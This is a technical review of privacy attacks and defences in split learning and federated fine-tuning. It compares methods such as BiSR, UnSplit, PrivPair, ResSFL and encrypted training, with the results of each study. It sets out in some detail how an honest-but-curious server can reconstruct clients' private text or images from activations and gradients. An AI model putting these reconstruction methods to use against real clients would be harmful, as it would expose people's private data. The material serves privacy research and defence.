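*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* also found that early layers leak more than later ones. The 2025 paper reports that two attacks recovered over 90% of the text, and that a third, which relied on fewer assumptions, recovered over 50% in most cases. Clients in split fine-tuning usually hold only the early layers, to reduce their computation.

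### The published model as a substitute for the client's

All the exact recoveries above assume that the attacker has the right weights. During split fine-tuning, the edge server doesn't have them, because each client changes its weights at every step. But it has the weights each client started from, because the clients either download a public model or receive part of the server owner's model. Chen and colleagues call this semi-white-box access, and their attack relies on the fine-tuned weights staying close to the starting weights.

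Nikolaou and colleagues provide some theoretical support by proving that SIPIT still finds the right token when a hidden state shifts by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Their theorem is about noise, but a change in the client's weights shifts the hidden states in the same way. But the guarantee covers only small shifts. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest texts they compared were only 0.001 apart, so experiments are needed to find how much fine-tuning an attack can tolerate.

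Chen and colleagues designed an attack called BiSR for this setting. The server is honest-but-curious and works in three stages.

1. It runs public text x′ through its own copy of the client's first layers, with the published weights w₀, and trains a small decoder r to recover the tokens by minimising CrossEntropy(r(f(x′; w₀)), x′). It then applies r to the client's smashed data to get a first draft of the text.
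2. It improves the draft using the gradient that the client sends back from its last layers. Because the server also has the published version of those layers, it can adjust a guess at the labels until the guess produces nearly the same gradient. The labels are the text shifted by one place, so better labels mean a better draft.
3. It converts the draft into embeddings, adjusts them until f(ẽ; w₀) points in nearly the same direction as the smashed data z, and replaces each one with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

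Similar gradient attacks on federated learning often recover the right words in the wrong order. Here the server already has the hidden state that entered the client's last layers at each position, so the word order is fixed.

The researchers tested BiSR on Llama 2 with LoRA adapters and the client's first cut after block 6. They trained the decoder on news articles in which they had replaced names and dates with similar ones. Scores are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 100. The first column gives results for a decoder trained on a copy of the client's layers without the published weights.

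| Private text | Decoder, no published weights | Decoder, published weights | Full BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 92.6 |
| Maths problems | 42.3 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Practical questions | 32.6 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia | 47.2 | 95.9 | 98.5 |
| News with names and dates | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 |

The published weights make a large difference on all tasks except programming tasks, which look least like the news articles. The other two stages make up most of that gap. BiSR scored between 92.6 and 99.8 on a larger GPT-2, and between 86.5 and 100 on ChatGLM3, a Chinese model with 6 billion weights.

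To test whether more fine-tuning would protect the clients, Chen and colleagues first trained the client's layers on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps, without updating the server's copy. BiSR's score on the practical questions was 93.2 with no extra training and 95.1 after 24,000 steps. It scored 96.5 when the client used Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2, and the server knew only Llama 2's weights. Based on a comparison with image models, Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack's tolerance for mismatched weights may be particular to language models.

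When a split system starts from a published model, any edge server has nearly white-box access without a fed server's help, so withholding the averaged adapters from it hides very little. If the client's starting model is unknown, the server can try to identify it. Dong and colleagues do this by comparing hidden states with those of known public models, reasoning that a fine-tuned model stays close to its original.

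### Why another study found little leakage

Yao and Li, at the University of Toronto, concluded that split learning can preserve privacy when clients fine-tune large language models. They tested GPT-2, OPT, OpenChat, Qwen and two generations of Llama, with the embedding layer and first block on the client. Their server also has the published weights but not the client's updates. The table shows the share of tokens the server recovered.

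| Model | First training step | Second step, all weights trained | Second step, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| OPT | 43.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1% | 0.0% | not reported |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama 2 | 36.1% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The two studies differ mainly in how the server uses what it knows. Yao and Li tested only a version of UnSplit, which has to estimate the client's weights as well as the input. Their version started from the published weights and searched for embeddings instead of pixels. Those weights are exactly right in the first training step, so UnSplit can only make them worse by adjusting them to fit a wrong guess at the text. From the second step on, it tries to estimate how the client's weights have changed. BiSR instead keeps the published weights and relies on the vocabulary to compensate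 for their small mismatch with the client's weights.

Text length also affects recovery. Yao and Li used texts of 1,024 tokens, and UnSplit guesses all the tokens together. In the second step on GPT-2, UnSplit's accuracy fell from over 80% with 128 tokens to under 1% with 256. Yao and Li attribute this to the number of inputs that could produce the same features. That argument applies to arbitrary embeddings, but a server recovering text only has to distinguish between real tokens. A left-to-right search also avoids the problem, because a longer text adds steps without making the search at each step larger.

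Dropout is a more serious obstacle. During training, it sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so the client's hidden states don't exactly match what the server computes, even for the right text. Without dropout, UnSplit recovered over 80% of tokens from GPT-2 in the second step and over 50% from OPT. SIPIT recovered text exactly, but the researchers tested it on finished models, so it's unclear whether it could cope with dropout. However, Dong and colleagues tried dropout as a defence, along with rounding the hidden states and two kinds of noise, and found that none could stop their trained decoder without badly damaging the model's output.

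Yao and Li also blame layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state by its mean and variance. They argue that the server lacks averages that the client's layers have built up during training. This explanation is probably wrong, because standard layer normalisation keeps no such averages and computes the mean and variance afresh from each vector.

They left out decoders on the grounds that the server would need text similar to the private data, and a server with such text would already have breached the client's privacy. Chen and colleagues' results are evidence against this. When they trained their decoder on one kind of text and attacked another, it scored between 39 and 97 on its own. The decoder seems to learn mainly what each token looks like after passing through the client's layers. It scored 95.6 on the original news articles when trained on news with the names replaced by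 other names, but only 74.2 when the names were masked out. So the server needs ordinary text with a wide range of words, which anyone can download. Attacks such as SIPIT need no extra text.

Yao and Li recommend that clients use public text for the first training step, since their attack worked best on that step. This would protect clients against UnSplit but probably not against BiSR, which worked just as well after 24,000 steps of training on unrelated text.

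### Hiding the text with a secret adapter

Adding noise to the smashed data is a common defence for images, but it works poorly for language models. In the U-shaped split, the server can take the hidden states it returns to the client, run them through its own copy of the client's last layers, and read off the predicted tokens. Fine-tuning is meant to improve these predictions, so noise strong enough to spoil them also spoils the training, and weaker noise becomes less effective as the model learns.

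Noise on the smashed data also has little effect on the gradients the client sends from its last layers. Chen and colleagues added enough noise to raise Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 31.8 to 112.7. A pure gradient-matching attack still scored 60.8, down from 67.1.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivPair, a system that assumes an honest-but-curious server that both runs the middle blocks and averages the clients' sub-models. A stricter test also lets the server see the clients' weights after every training step. Each client adds two small adapters of its own, W₁ and W₂, and never sends them to the server.

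The first adapter changes the smashed data before the client sends them:

z′ = z + h₁(z)

The server runs its middle blocks on z′ and returns the result, s′. The second adapter repairs this result before it reaches the client's last layers:

ŝ = s′ + h₂(s′, z′ − z)

Here h₁ and h₂ are small neural networks. The client can undo much of the damage because it has z′ − z, the change it made, and the server doesn't.

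The client trains both adapters on public text before fine-tuning begins. W₁ learns to make the server's predictions as different as possible from the normal ones, but its training also penalizes changes that W₂ can't repair. W₂ learns to restore the returned hidden states and the final predictions to what they would have been without the disguise. During fine-tuning, the backward pass skips both adapters, and the client periodically retrains them for a short time to keep up with the changing model. The server's blocks stay fixed because they receive only disguised inputs and would otherwise adapt to them. After fine-tuning, the server can use the model without the adapters.

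The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests that the model sorts into 77 types. The attack is BiSR. The text it recovers is scored by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. NoPeek is a defence that trains the client's layers so that their output depends less on the input.

| Defence | BiSR score | Classification accuracy |
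|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 70.9% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 0.958 | 62.4% |
| Noise on the smashed data | 0.968 | 52.5% |
| NoPeek | 0.974 | 0.0% |
| PrivPair | 0.080 | 66.4% |

Adding noise to the smashed data left the fine-tuned model less accurate than the 54.3% it scored before fine-tuning, and BiSR still recovered nearly all the text. PrivPair reduced accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. On the longer texts in a collection of mental-health dialogues, BiSR scored between 0.11 and 0.27 against PrivPair, depending on the model, and at least 0.95 without a defence.

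The two adapters add modest overhead. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, they took 144 MB of memory on top of the 2,655 MB for the client's part of a smaller Llama model, and they barely slowed each step. Total training time rose by about 40%, mostly because of the initial adapter training, which would matter less in a longer run.

The BiSR test was easier on PrivPair than a determined attack would be. Jin and colleagues used a decoder trained on ordinary smashed data and didn't retrain it on disguised data, arguing that the server can't produce matching pairs without W₁. That rules out retraining the decoder directly, but FORA and SDAR learned to imitate unknown client layers without such pairs. Against PrivPair, the server would have to imitate only one small adapter, since it already has the weights of the layers before it. Jin and colleagues don't test such an attack.

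In the federated experiments, 64 clients formed eight groups, each sharing one pair of adapters. Sharing adapters suits an institution with many devices, but a single client that passed its adapters to the server would expose everyone in its group.

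## Which changes to training or to the activations make reconstruction harder?

PrivPair protects text because the client keeps a small part of the network secret. Most other defences keep nothing secret and instead try to reduce the information in the activations. A client can cut the network deeper, send fewer numbers, add noise, train its layers to hide the input, or transform the activations before sending them. The server still has to learn the task from the activations, so each method reduces accuracy or adds computation. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, reviewed the published attacks and defences and found that gaps remain.

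### How strong was the test attack?

A defence can score well only because the attacker was weak or ignored the defence. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. If the attack uses a decoder, the decoder should at least be trained on defended activations.

In *ResSFL*, Li and colleagues also applied several older defences to their VGG-11 network and attacked each one with four decoders. In these attacks, the server knows the client's weights and the defence. The table gives the strongest setting they tried for each defence, with the mean squared error of the smallest decoder and of the best one. Without a defence, the network was 68.5% accurate and the best decoder's error was 0.005.

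| Defence | Accuracy | Error, smallest decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Laplace) noise on the activations | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Setting a quarter of the activations to zero at random | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Noise computed to mislead a decoder | 62.0% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Distance-correlation training | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Sending 4 channels instead of 128 | 58.0% | 0.032 | 0.020 |

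The gap between the two decoders is widest for distance-correlation training, explained below. No older defence raised the best decoder's error above 0.02 without reducing accuracy by at least five points.

Li and colleagues chose an error of 0.02 as their target for a resistant network. This is lenient, since SDAR's pictures still looked good at about that error.

### Cutting deeper and sending less

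The simplest change is to move the cut deeper into the network. *Guarding the Middle* tested three cut depths in ResNet-18, on clients that already used the paper's own defence. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.762 when the client ran one residual block, 0.547 with two and 0.035 with three. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.882, 0.572 and 0.043.

The attacker in these tests was a plain decoder, roughly the client's layers in reverse. SDAR's error was still falling when the client ran every convolutional layer, so a deep cut probably protects less than these figures suggest. A deeper cut also gives the client more work. In VGG-11, the client does 2.1 million operations per image with one layer, 21.5 million with two and 41.6 million with three, out of 153.7 million for the whole network.

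Thapa and colleagues thought a server would be highly unlikely to infer the data if the client had large fully connected layers, but they warned that small client networks were riskier. That warning applies to most real systems, because clients usually run a few convolutional layers.

A client can also send fewer numbers. Li and colleagues did this with a bottleneck, a convolutional layer that reduces the number of channels followed by one that restores it. With four channels, the client sends 256 numbers for an image that contains 3,072. The activations alone can't determine the image, but the best decoder reached an error of 0.020, or about 17 decibels, because it had learned from other images what pictures usually look like and filled in the rest. Counting equations and unknowns therefore overestimates the protection when the attacker has similar data.

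### Noise and what differential privacy covers

Noise blurs the activations, and differential privacy is the standard way to state how much it hides. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) ∈ R] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much the probability of a result can change when any one record is removed, and δ is a small probability that this guarantee fails. When ε is small, the result is almost as likely without the record, so it reveals little about that record. A budget of 0.5 allows the probabilities with and without the record to differ by up to a factor of 1.6, and a budget of 2 by up to 7.4. A budget of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, which on its own rules out very little.

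Thapa and colleagues use noise in two places. One is the client's weight update. The client computes a separate gradient g for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C:

ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

In differentially private training, the client clips each record's gradient, adds Gaussian noise, averages the results and updates its weights. Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The privacy guarantee covers the weights that the client uploads to the fed server.

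Adding noise to the client's weights doesn't protect the smashed data, as Thapa and colleagues point out. It also doesn't stop a server that holds both the weights and the activations from reconstructing the input, because the client computes the activations with those same noisy weights. In the toy layer, the noise might turn the row (1, 1) into (1.2, 0.9), but a server that receives the new row can solve for the input the same way as before.

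The client can also add noise inside its own layers. After the first convolution, it adds Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε′, where Δ is the most that the layer's output can change for a given change in the input. The client's remaining layers run on the noisy values, and no later computation can weaken the guarantee. This technique, PixelDP, comes from work on stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Its guarantee therefore compares images that differ only slightly, and it gives much less protection against a server trying to tell two quite different images apart.

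Thapa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on MNIST with five clients and AlexNet, an early image classifier. They kept the privacy budget for the weight updates at 0.5.

| Budget of the noise layer (ε′) | Accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| No noise layer | 78% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 40% |

The same network reached 96.9% accuracy without noise in a separate, longer run, so the noise on the weight updates was probably already reducing accuracy substantially. Thapa and colleagues ran no reconstruction attack on the noisy system, and they left a detailed analysis of the noise layer's guarantee to future work.

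That guarantee weakens when a client repeatedly releases results about the same record, because the privacy budgets add up. With 50 rounds of five epochs each, the edge server receives each record's activations 250 times, and a budget of 0.5 per pass becomes 125 in total, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A server could exploit this by averaging, since the mean of 250 copies with independent noise has about a sixteenth of the noise of one copy. The gain would be smaller in practice because the server would first have to work out which activations belong to the same record, and the client's weights change between passes.

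### Adding the noise only once

In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one client owns the data and several other clients do the server's share of the training. The data owner runs its records through a pretrained encoder and adds noise only once, then uploads the results. The trainers reuse these stored activations in every epoch, so the privacy budget doesn't grow, but the data owner's layers can't learn from the task.

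The client scales each record's activations so that their absolute values sum to at most S, then adds Laplace noise with scale 2S/ε to each activation. Together, these steps guarantee ε-differential privacy for any two records, however different they are. The system also replaces each true label with several secret pseudo-labels.

Deng and colleagues tested the noise against an attack modelled on UnSplit, in which a trainer knows the encoder's architecture but not its weights. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions.

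| Privacy budget ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Accuracy fell by at most 3% at a budget of 2, and in a few cases it rose by about 1% at a budget of 10.

These accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the privacy guarantee. Under a budget of 2, one image can be at most 7.4 times as likely as another to produce a given noisy activation. With ten equally common classes, no classifier that sees one such activation can be right more than e²/(e² + 9) of the time, or about 45%. Networks that score around 90% on CIFAR-10 without noise therefore can't stay within 3% of that on properly protected inputs. Either the test images went through without noise, which leaves people who use the finished model unprotected, or the noise was weaker than the formula requires.

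UnSplit is also a weak attack because it uses no auxiliary images. An attacker with similar images could train a stand-in model and a decoder on noisy activations, and the decoder would learn to remove some of the noise. Deng and colleagues didn't test reconstruction by such an attacker.

The verifier, which checks that the trainers did their work, receives more than the trainers do because it gets the encoder's weights together with the noisy activations. Deng and colleagues assume that everyone trusts the verifier, but they allow one of the trainers to take the role. That trainer could mount a white-box attack, and only the noise would protect the data.

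### A proved limit on the reconstruction error

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell two inputs apart. A result based on Fisher information limits the reconstruction error directly. Fisher information measures how quickly the distribution of the noisy activations changes as the input changes. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) averages it over the input's values to get a number known as dFIL, and shows that

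MSE ≥ 1 / dFIL

for any unbiased attacker, meaning one whose guesses average out to the true input over many draws of the noise.

For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and an input of d numbers, dFIL is the sum of the squared slopes of every activation with respect to every input number, divided by dσ². In the toy layer, the slopes are the weights, and their squares add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. With σ = 1, dFIL is 7/2 and the error is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. A server that knows W and fits the input by least squares gets an average error of 0.39, which is above this minimum. To guarantee an error of at least 1, the client would need a noise variance of 3.5.

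The 2022 paper confirmed this on a small fully connected network, where an unbiased attack could not push the error below the limit.

However, real attackers are not unbiased. A server that has seen similar records and always guesses a typical one, (2.8, 1.2), has an error of 0.04 on the input (3, 1), well below 0.29. Attacks that use total variation, trained decoders or generative models also draw on this kind of knowledge. The limit therefore describes how much the activations reveal, but not how close an attacker with auxiliary data can get.

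Noise with a privacy guarantee also substantially reduces accuracy when clients run only a few layers. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, trace this loss to noise added to redundant information in the activations. Their method removes the redundant information before adding noise calibrated to a privacy guarantee. They report a better balance of accuracy and privacy than earlier defences for trained image models that the client uses on new inputs.

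### Training the client's layers to reveal less

Clients can also change what their layers learn, instead of disturbing the activations afterwards. The older method uses distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. This measure compares the distances between every pair of images in a batch with the distances between their activations. The correlation is high if images that are far apart also tend to have activations that are far apart. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are independent, to 1.

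As Erdoğan and colleagues describe it, the client adds this measure to the usual loss:

α₁ · DCOR(X, f(X)) + α₂ · L(Y, Ŷ)

X is a batch of inputs, f(X) its smashed data, Y the labels and Ŷ the predictions. DCOR is the logarithm of the distance correlation, and α₁ and α₂ set the balance between privacy and accuracy. The client can compute the first term without the server.

Activations can be easy to invert even when their distance correlation with the images is low. A scrambled code can identify every image exactly even if distances between codes reveal little about distances between images. A decoder with enough capacity can learn such a code, which helps explain why the larger decoders did so much better than the smallest one. UnSplit doesn't depend on distances between images either, because it looks for one image that reproduces one set of activations. Erdoğan and colleagues tested it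 against proposed protections for split learning and concluded that split learning without encryption gives "no more than a false sense of security".

The distance-correlation defence is weaker still against a malicious server. The server's hijacking gradient and the distance-correlation term both update the same weights, so the server can outweigh the defence by multiplying its loss by a large number. The client cannot tell that the larger gradient is not part of the agreed task.

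The alternative is to train against an actual attacker. In *ResSFL*, each client holds a decoder D and plays the attacker against its own layers. Training looks for

min over w and v, max over D: Σ [ L(g(f(x; w); v), y) + λ · SSIM(D(f(x; w)), x) ]

The decoder learns to reconstruct the images as well as possible. The client's and server's layers then learn to classify correctly while keeping the decoder's SSIM low. This works only if the decoder is strong. The client's layers soon push a weak decoder's SSIM so low that there is nothing left to learn from, and a real attacker with a better decoder still reconstructs the images. The strongest decoder needs far more computation than the client's layers, and it has to run on the client because it needs the original images.

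*ResSFL* moves this work to a well-equipped party, the expert, which could be one powerful client or an outsider. The expert trains a resistant network on a different dataset, with the strong decoder and an eight-channel bottleneck. The clients then start from the expert's layers. This protects the early epochs, when a network trained from scratch is most exposed. During their own training, the clients use a small decoder, update it only every fifth step and change their layers slowly.

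Li and colleagues moved a network from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with two clients and compared three ways of treating the expert's layers.

| Treatment of the expert's layers | Accuracy | Best decoder's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 68.5% | 0.005 |
| Keep them fixed | 62.4% | 0.077 |
| Train them slowly, without a decoder | 67.9% | 0.022 |
| Train them slowly, with a small decoder | 67.5% | 0.050 |

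The last version lowered accuracy by only one point and increased the client's computation by about 27%. With 20 clients, accuracy was 66.6% and the reconstruction error was 0.048. Li and colleagues repeated the attack at several points between the first epoch and the last, and the error stayed above 0.02 each time. The attacker knew the client's current weights and trained its decoder on them, so this is one of the better tests of a defence in split federated learning.

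Some doubt remains because the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.547, well above the 0.3 threshold for a recognisable image. The main comparison also used only trained decoders, and attacks that search with a generative model came later.

The protection also depends on the expert's data. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 gave a reconstruction error of only 0.005, about the same as with no defence, and moving to MNIST gave 0.003. On photographs of faces, the error was 0.021 and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that resistance carries over from a dataset that is hard to protect to an easier one, but not the reverse. A hospital couldn't easily know in advance which case applied to its scans.

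### Projecting the activations onto fewer numbers

*LightSplit* compresses the activations z with a fixed random matrix. The server draws a matrix R with d rows and k perpendicular columns of length 1 and sends it to every client before training. The client sends z̃ = Rᵀz, which has k numbers instead of d, and the server computes Rz̃ to restore the original size.

For the toy layer, take R to be the single column (0, 0.6, 0.8). The client multiplies its activations (3, 4, 2) by R to get 0.6·4 + 0.8·2 = 4, and the server turns this back into (0, 2.4, 3.2). Even a server that knows both W and R learns only that 0.6x₁ + 2.2x₂ = 4, which is true of (3, 1) and many other inputs.

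Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so the server can still separate the classes. The client also adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that pulls together the activations of images with the same label, so each activation looks more like a typical one for its class.

The researchers inserted the projection into the published code for SDAR, FORA and UnSplit. The attacker knows R, maps the activations back to full size and runs the original attack on them. The table shows SDAR on CIFAR-10 with an eightfold reduction. A higher LPIPS means the images look less alike.

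| What the client sends | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.832 | 21.2 | 0.290 |
| Activations from a learned compression layer | 0.678 | 17.3 | 0.352 |
| Projection only | 0.524 | 17.9 | 0.468 |
| Projection, λ = 0.01 | 0.374 | 15.8 | 0.497 |
| Projection, λ = 0.1 | 0.527 | 17.2 | 0.533 |

The learned layer compresses just as much but hides less, probably because it learns to keep whatever is most informative. With a 32-fold reduction and no penalty, SDAR's SSIM fell to about 0.35. Depending on the compression and on how the server restores the activations, accuracy fell by 3.2% to 6.0% from 87.2% on CIFAR-10, and by 5.0% to 13.7% from 59.5% on CIFAR-100. Unlike the other defences, this one reduces training traffic, which dropped from 152.6 GB to 4.8 GB at the highest compression with five clients and 100 epochs.

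The UnSplit results are much less informative, because the attack returned completely black images with identical errors at every compression level, for every λ and for five random matrices. A defence that gradually removed information would produce some variation, so the attack had more likely stopped working on this kind of input. The researchers would have needed to fix it before drawing any conclusion.

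The theory behind the method doesn't set a limit on reconstruction either. An inequality from information theory shows that z̃ can't contain more information about the image than z does, but not how much less it contains. *LightSplit* makes no formal privacy claim. It also cites a proof that someone with a good generative model of a signal can recover it from far fewer measurements than the signal has values. An obvious adaptive attack would therefore be to search a generator such as StyleGAN or Stable Diffusion for an image whose projected activations match, but *LightSplit* doesn't report one.

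The method has two limits that matter particularly for split federated learning. It does not protect against attacks that use shared weights, yet it kept its accuracy best when all clients shared one version of their layers. With separate layers for each client and λ at 0.01, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a third. The researchers also accept that a server can still learn what an average member of each class looks like. That may be harmless when the classes are cats and lorries, but in face recognition each class is one person, so the average shows that person's face.

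### Passing the activations through a diffusion model

*DiffusedSplitFed* protects medical images in a U-shaped split. In its simplest version, the client mixes random noise into its activations,

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ϵ

where ϵ is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The noise level changes at random from batch to batch. A small network then estimates the clean activations in a single step, and the client sends this estimate.

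The task is segmentation, in which the model outlines a region such as a skin lesion. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The table compares plain SplitFed with the simplest version.

| Images | SSIM, plain | SSIM, defended | IoU, plain | IoU, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.887 | 0.903 |
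| Human embryos | 0.762 | 0.537 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Ultrasound scans in labour | 0.754 | 0.682 | 0.878 | 0.886 |

The defence slightly improved segmentation and increased computation by about 11%. Clipping the activations and adding plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead reduced the IoU on skin lesions to between 0.66 and 0.77. This comparison covers only segmentation quality, so it doesn't show which method hides more for the same loss of quality.

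The reconstructions remain well above an SSIM of 0.3, and testing only first-round activations probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. The denoising network has had little training by then. It is trained to reproduce the original activations, so its output should get closer to them with every round and become easier to invert. This is an inference from the loss function, and attacking the final round would show whether it is correct.

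The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker who knows the denoising network's weights or noise schedule, and they claim no formal guarantee. Such an attacker is plausible in split federated learning, because clients also average their denoising networks, and whoever does the averaging has a copy of the defence.

### Averaging the activations of several clients

*Guarding the Middle* combines noise with a form of k-anonymity, which requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its raw images and computes its smashed data. The system then sorts the clients into groups of at least k, averages the smashed data within each group and trains the middle layers on the average. Most experiments used groups of three. Final accuracy was within 2 to 2.5% of the undefended system.

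The researchers tested the defence on three networks and four image sets. In ten of the twelve combinations, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.21 or less even without the defence, so the attack had failed. The table shows the SSIM for the other two, both with ResNet-18.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.846 |
| Noise only | 0.922 | 0.758 |
| Averaging only | 0.752 | 0.852 |
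| Both | 0.547 | 0.572 |

Neither part does much alone on both image sets, but the combination helps. Moving the cut one block deeper lowered the score far more.

The noise also gives almost no differential privacy guarantee. Two CIFAR images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to √3,072, or about 55, apart. The noise in the combined defence has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the usual formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε in the thousands. Any protection comes from how poorly the decoder reconstructs images from the changed activations, which only experiments can measure.

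Averaging creates a new risk because one server must first receive each client's smashed data. The paper assigns this role to the parameter server, its name for the fed server, which also collects the clients' sub-models. The edge server receives only group averages, but the fed server holds both the individual activations and the weights that produced them. The threat model covers only a curious edge server, so the tests don't measure what the fed server could recover.

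## Can encryption hide the activations or the sub-models?

The defences in the previous section leave the server with activations it can read, even if they are noisy or compressed. Encryption can hide the activations entirely, which leaves the server nothing to invert. It can also hide the clients' sub-models from whoever averages them, but this protects less, because a server that can read the activations can still train a substitute for the sub-model.

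### Training on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets people compute on data without decrypting it. If E(a) is the encryption of a number a, anyone can combine E(a) and E(b) into E(a + b), or multiply E(a) by a known number k to get E(ka), but only the holder of the secret key can read the result.

In the toy example, the client's activations are (3, 4, 2). Suppose the server's only layer has weights (1, 2, −1). The client sends E(3), E(4) and E(2), and the server computes

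E(3) + 2·E(4) − E(2) = E(3 + 8 − 2) = E(9)

The client decrypts this and gets 9. The server has run its layer without seeing the activations or the output.

Larger networks are harder to run on encrypted data. Split learning researchers mostly use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and computes on them approximately. Each message contains random noise that grows with every multiplication, so after a fixed number of multiplications the result becomes unusable unless a slow extra step refreshes the message. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate ReLU.

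In *Split Ways* (2023), Khan, Nguyen and Michalas trained a small network this way to classify heartbeats into five types. They used the U-shaped split, which keeps the labels with the client. One training step works as follows.

1. The client runs two convolutional layers, encrypts the resulting 256 activations per heartbeat and sends them.
2. The server applies its one fully connected layer to the encrypted activations and returns five encrypted outputs.
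3. The client decrypts the outputs, converts them to probabilities and computes the loss.
4. The client sends the server the gradients it needs to update its layer.
5. The server updates its weights and returns the gradient for the activations, which the client uses to update its own layers.

The whole network has 2,061 weights, of which the server's layer holds 1,285.

### How the gradients gave the activations away

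In step 4, the client sent two unencrypted gradients, one for the outputs and one for the server's weights. This kept the server's weights readable and prevented noise from building up. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that it also revealed the activations, because the weight gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the activations. In the toy example, an output gradient of 0.5 gives a weight gradient of (1.5, 2, 1), and dividing by 0.5 gives the activations, (3, 4, 2).

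When a batch contains several heartbeats, the server has to invert a matrix instead of dividing by a number. This is possible if the batch has as many examples as the layer has outputs. In *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023), the server requested batches of five and recovered activations that closely resembled the client's.

In the corrected protocol, the client sends only the output gradient. The server multiplies it by the encrypted activations, so the server's updated weights are also encrypted. To clear the noise, the server adds a secret mask to the encrypted weights and sends the result to the client, which decrypts and returns it. The server then removes the mask.

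This step appears to bring back the leak. If it follows every batch, as in the published algorithm, the server can read its weights before and after each update. The difference is the step size times the weight gradient, which the client was supposed to stop revealing. In the toy example, a step size of 0.1 changes the weights from (1, 2, −1) to (0.85, 1.8, −1.1), and the server can work out (1.5, 2, 1) from the change. This attack is inferred from the protocol and has not been tested.

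A later version of the original protocol, *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), still sends both gradients. Its security proof covers attacks by an outsider who intercepts or alters messages, but not attacks by the server.

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) is a safer design that keeps the server's weights encrypted throughout training. It has one client and reverses the usual split. The server stores the data and runs the first layers, while the client keeps the labels and runs the last ones. The client can also encrypt the data. This suits an organisation that wants to outsource storage, but not hospitals that want to keep their scans. Kanpak and colleagues report training up to 210 times faster than earlier encrypted alternatives, and they also tested blocks from ResNet.

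### The cost of encrypted training

The table compares the heartbeat protocols with ordinary split learning on the same network. All figures for time and traffic are per epoch.

| Protocol | Batch size | Accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 4 | 88.1% | 8.6 seconds | 0.033 GB |
| *Split Ways*, most accurate setting | 4 | 85.4% | 4.2 hours | 4,490 GB |
| *Split Ways*, heaviest setting | 4 | 85.3% | 14.0 hours | 37,840 GB |
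| *Split Without a Leak* | 4 | 83.5% | 2.3 hours | 240 GB |
| *Split Without a Leak* | 64 | 62.1% | 16 minutes | 18 GB |

Nguyen and colleagues describe their protocol as about six times faster than *Split Ways*, with about 160 times less traffic, but those figures compare it with the heaviest setting. Against the most accurate setting, it was 1.8 times faster and used 19 times less traffic. Ten epochs would still take more than 22 hours, compared with less than a minute and a half without encryption.

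Larger batches are more efficient because each encrypted message carries more data, but the extra noise reduces accuracy. On a second set of heart recordings, with a network of 12,013 weights, one encrypted epoch took almost 28 hours, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 58.7%.

These networks are very small, and the client still runs every convolutional layer, so encryption removes much of the benefit of split learning. Khan and Michalas's survey rates homomorphic encryption as highly private but as requiring a lot of computation and communication.

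### Dividing the activations between two servers

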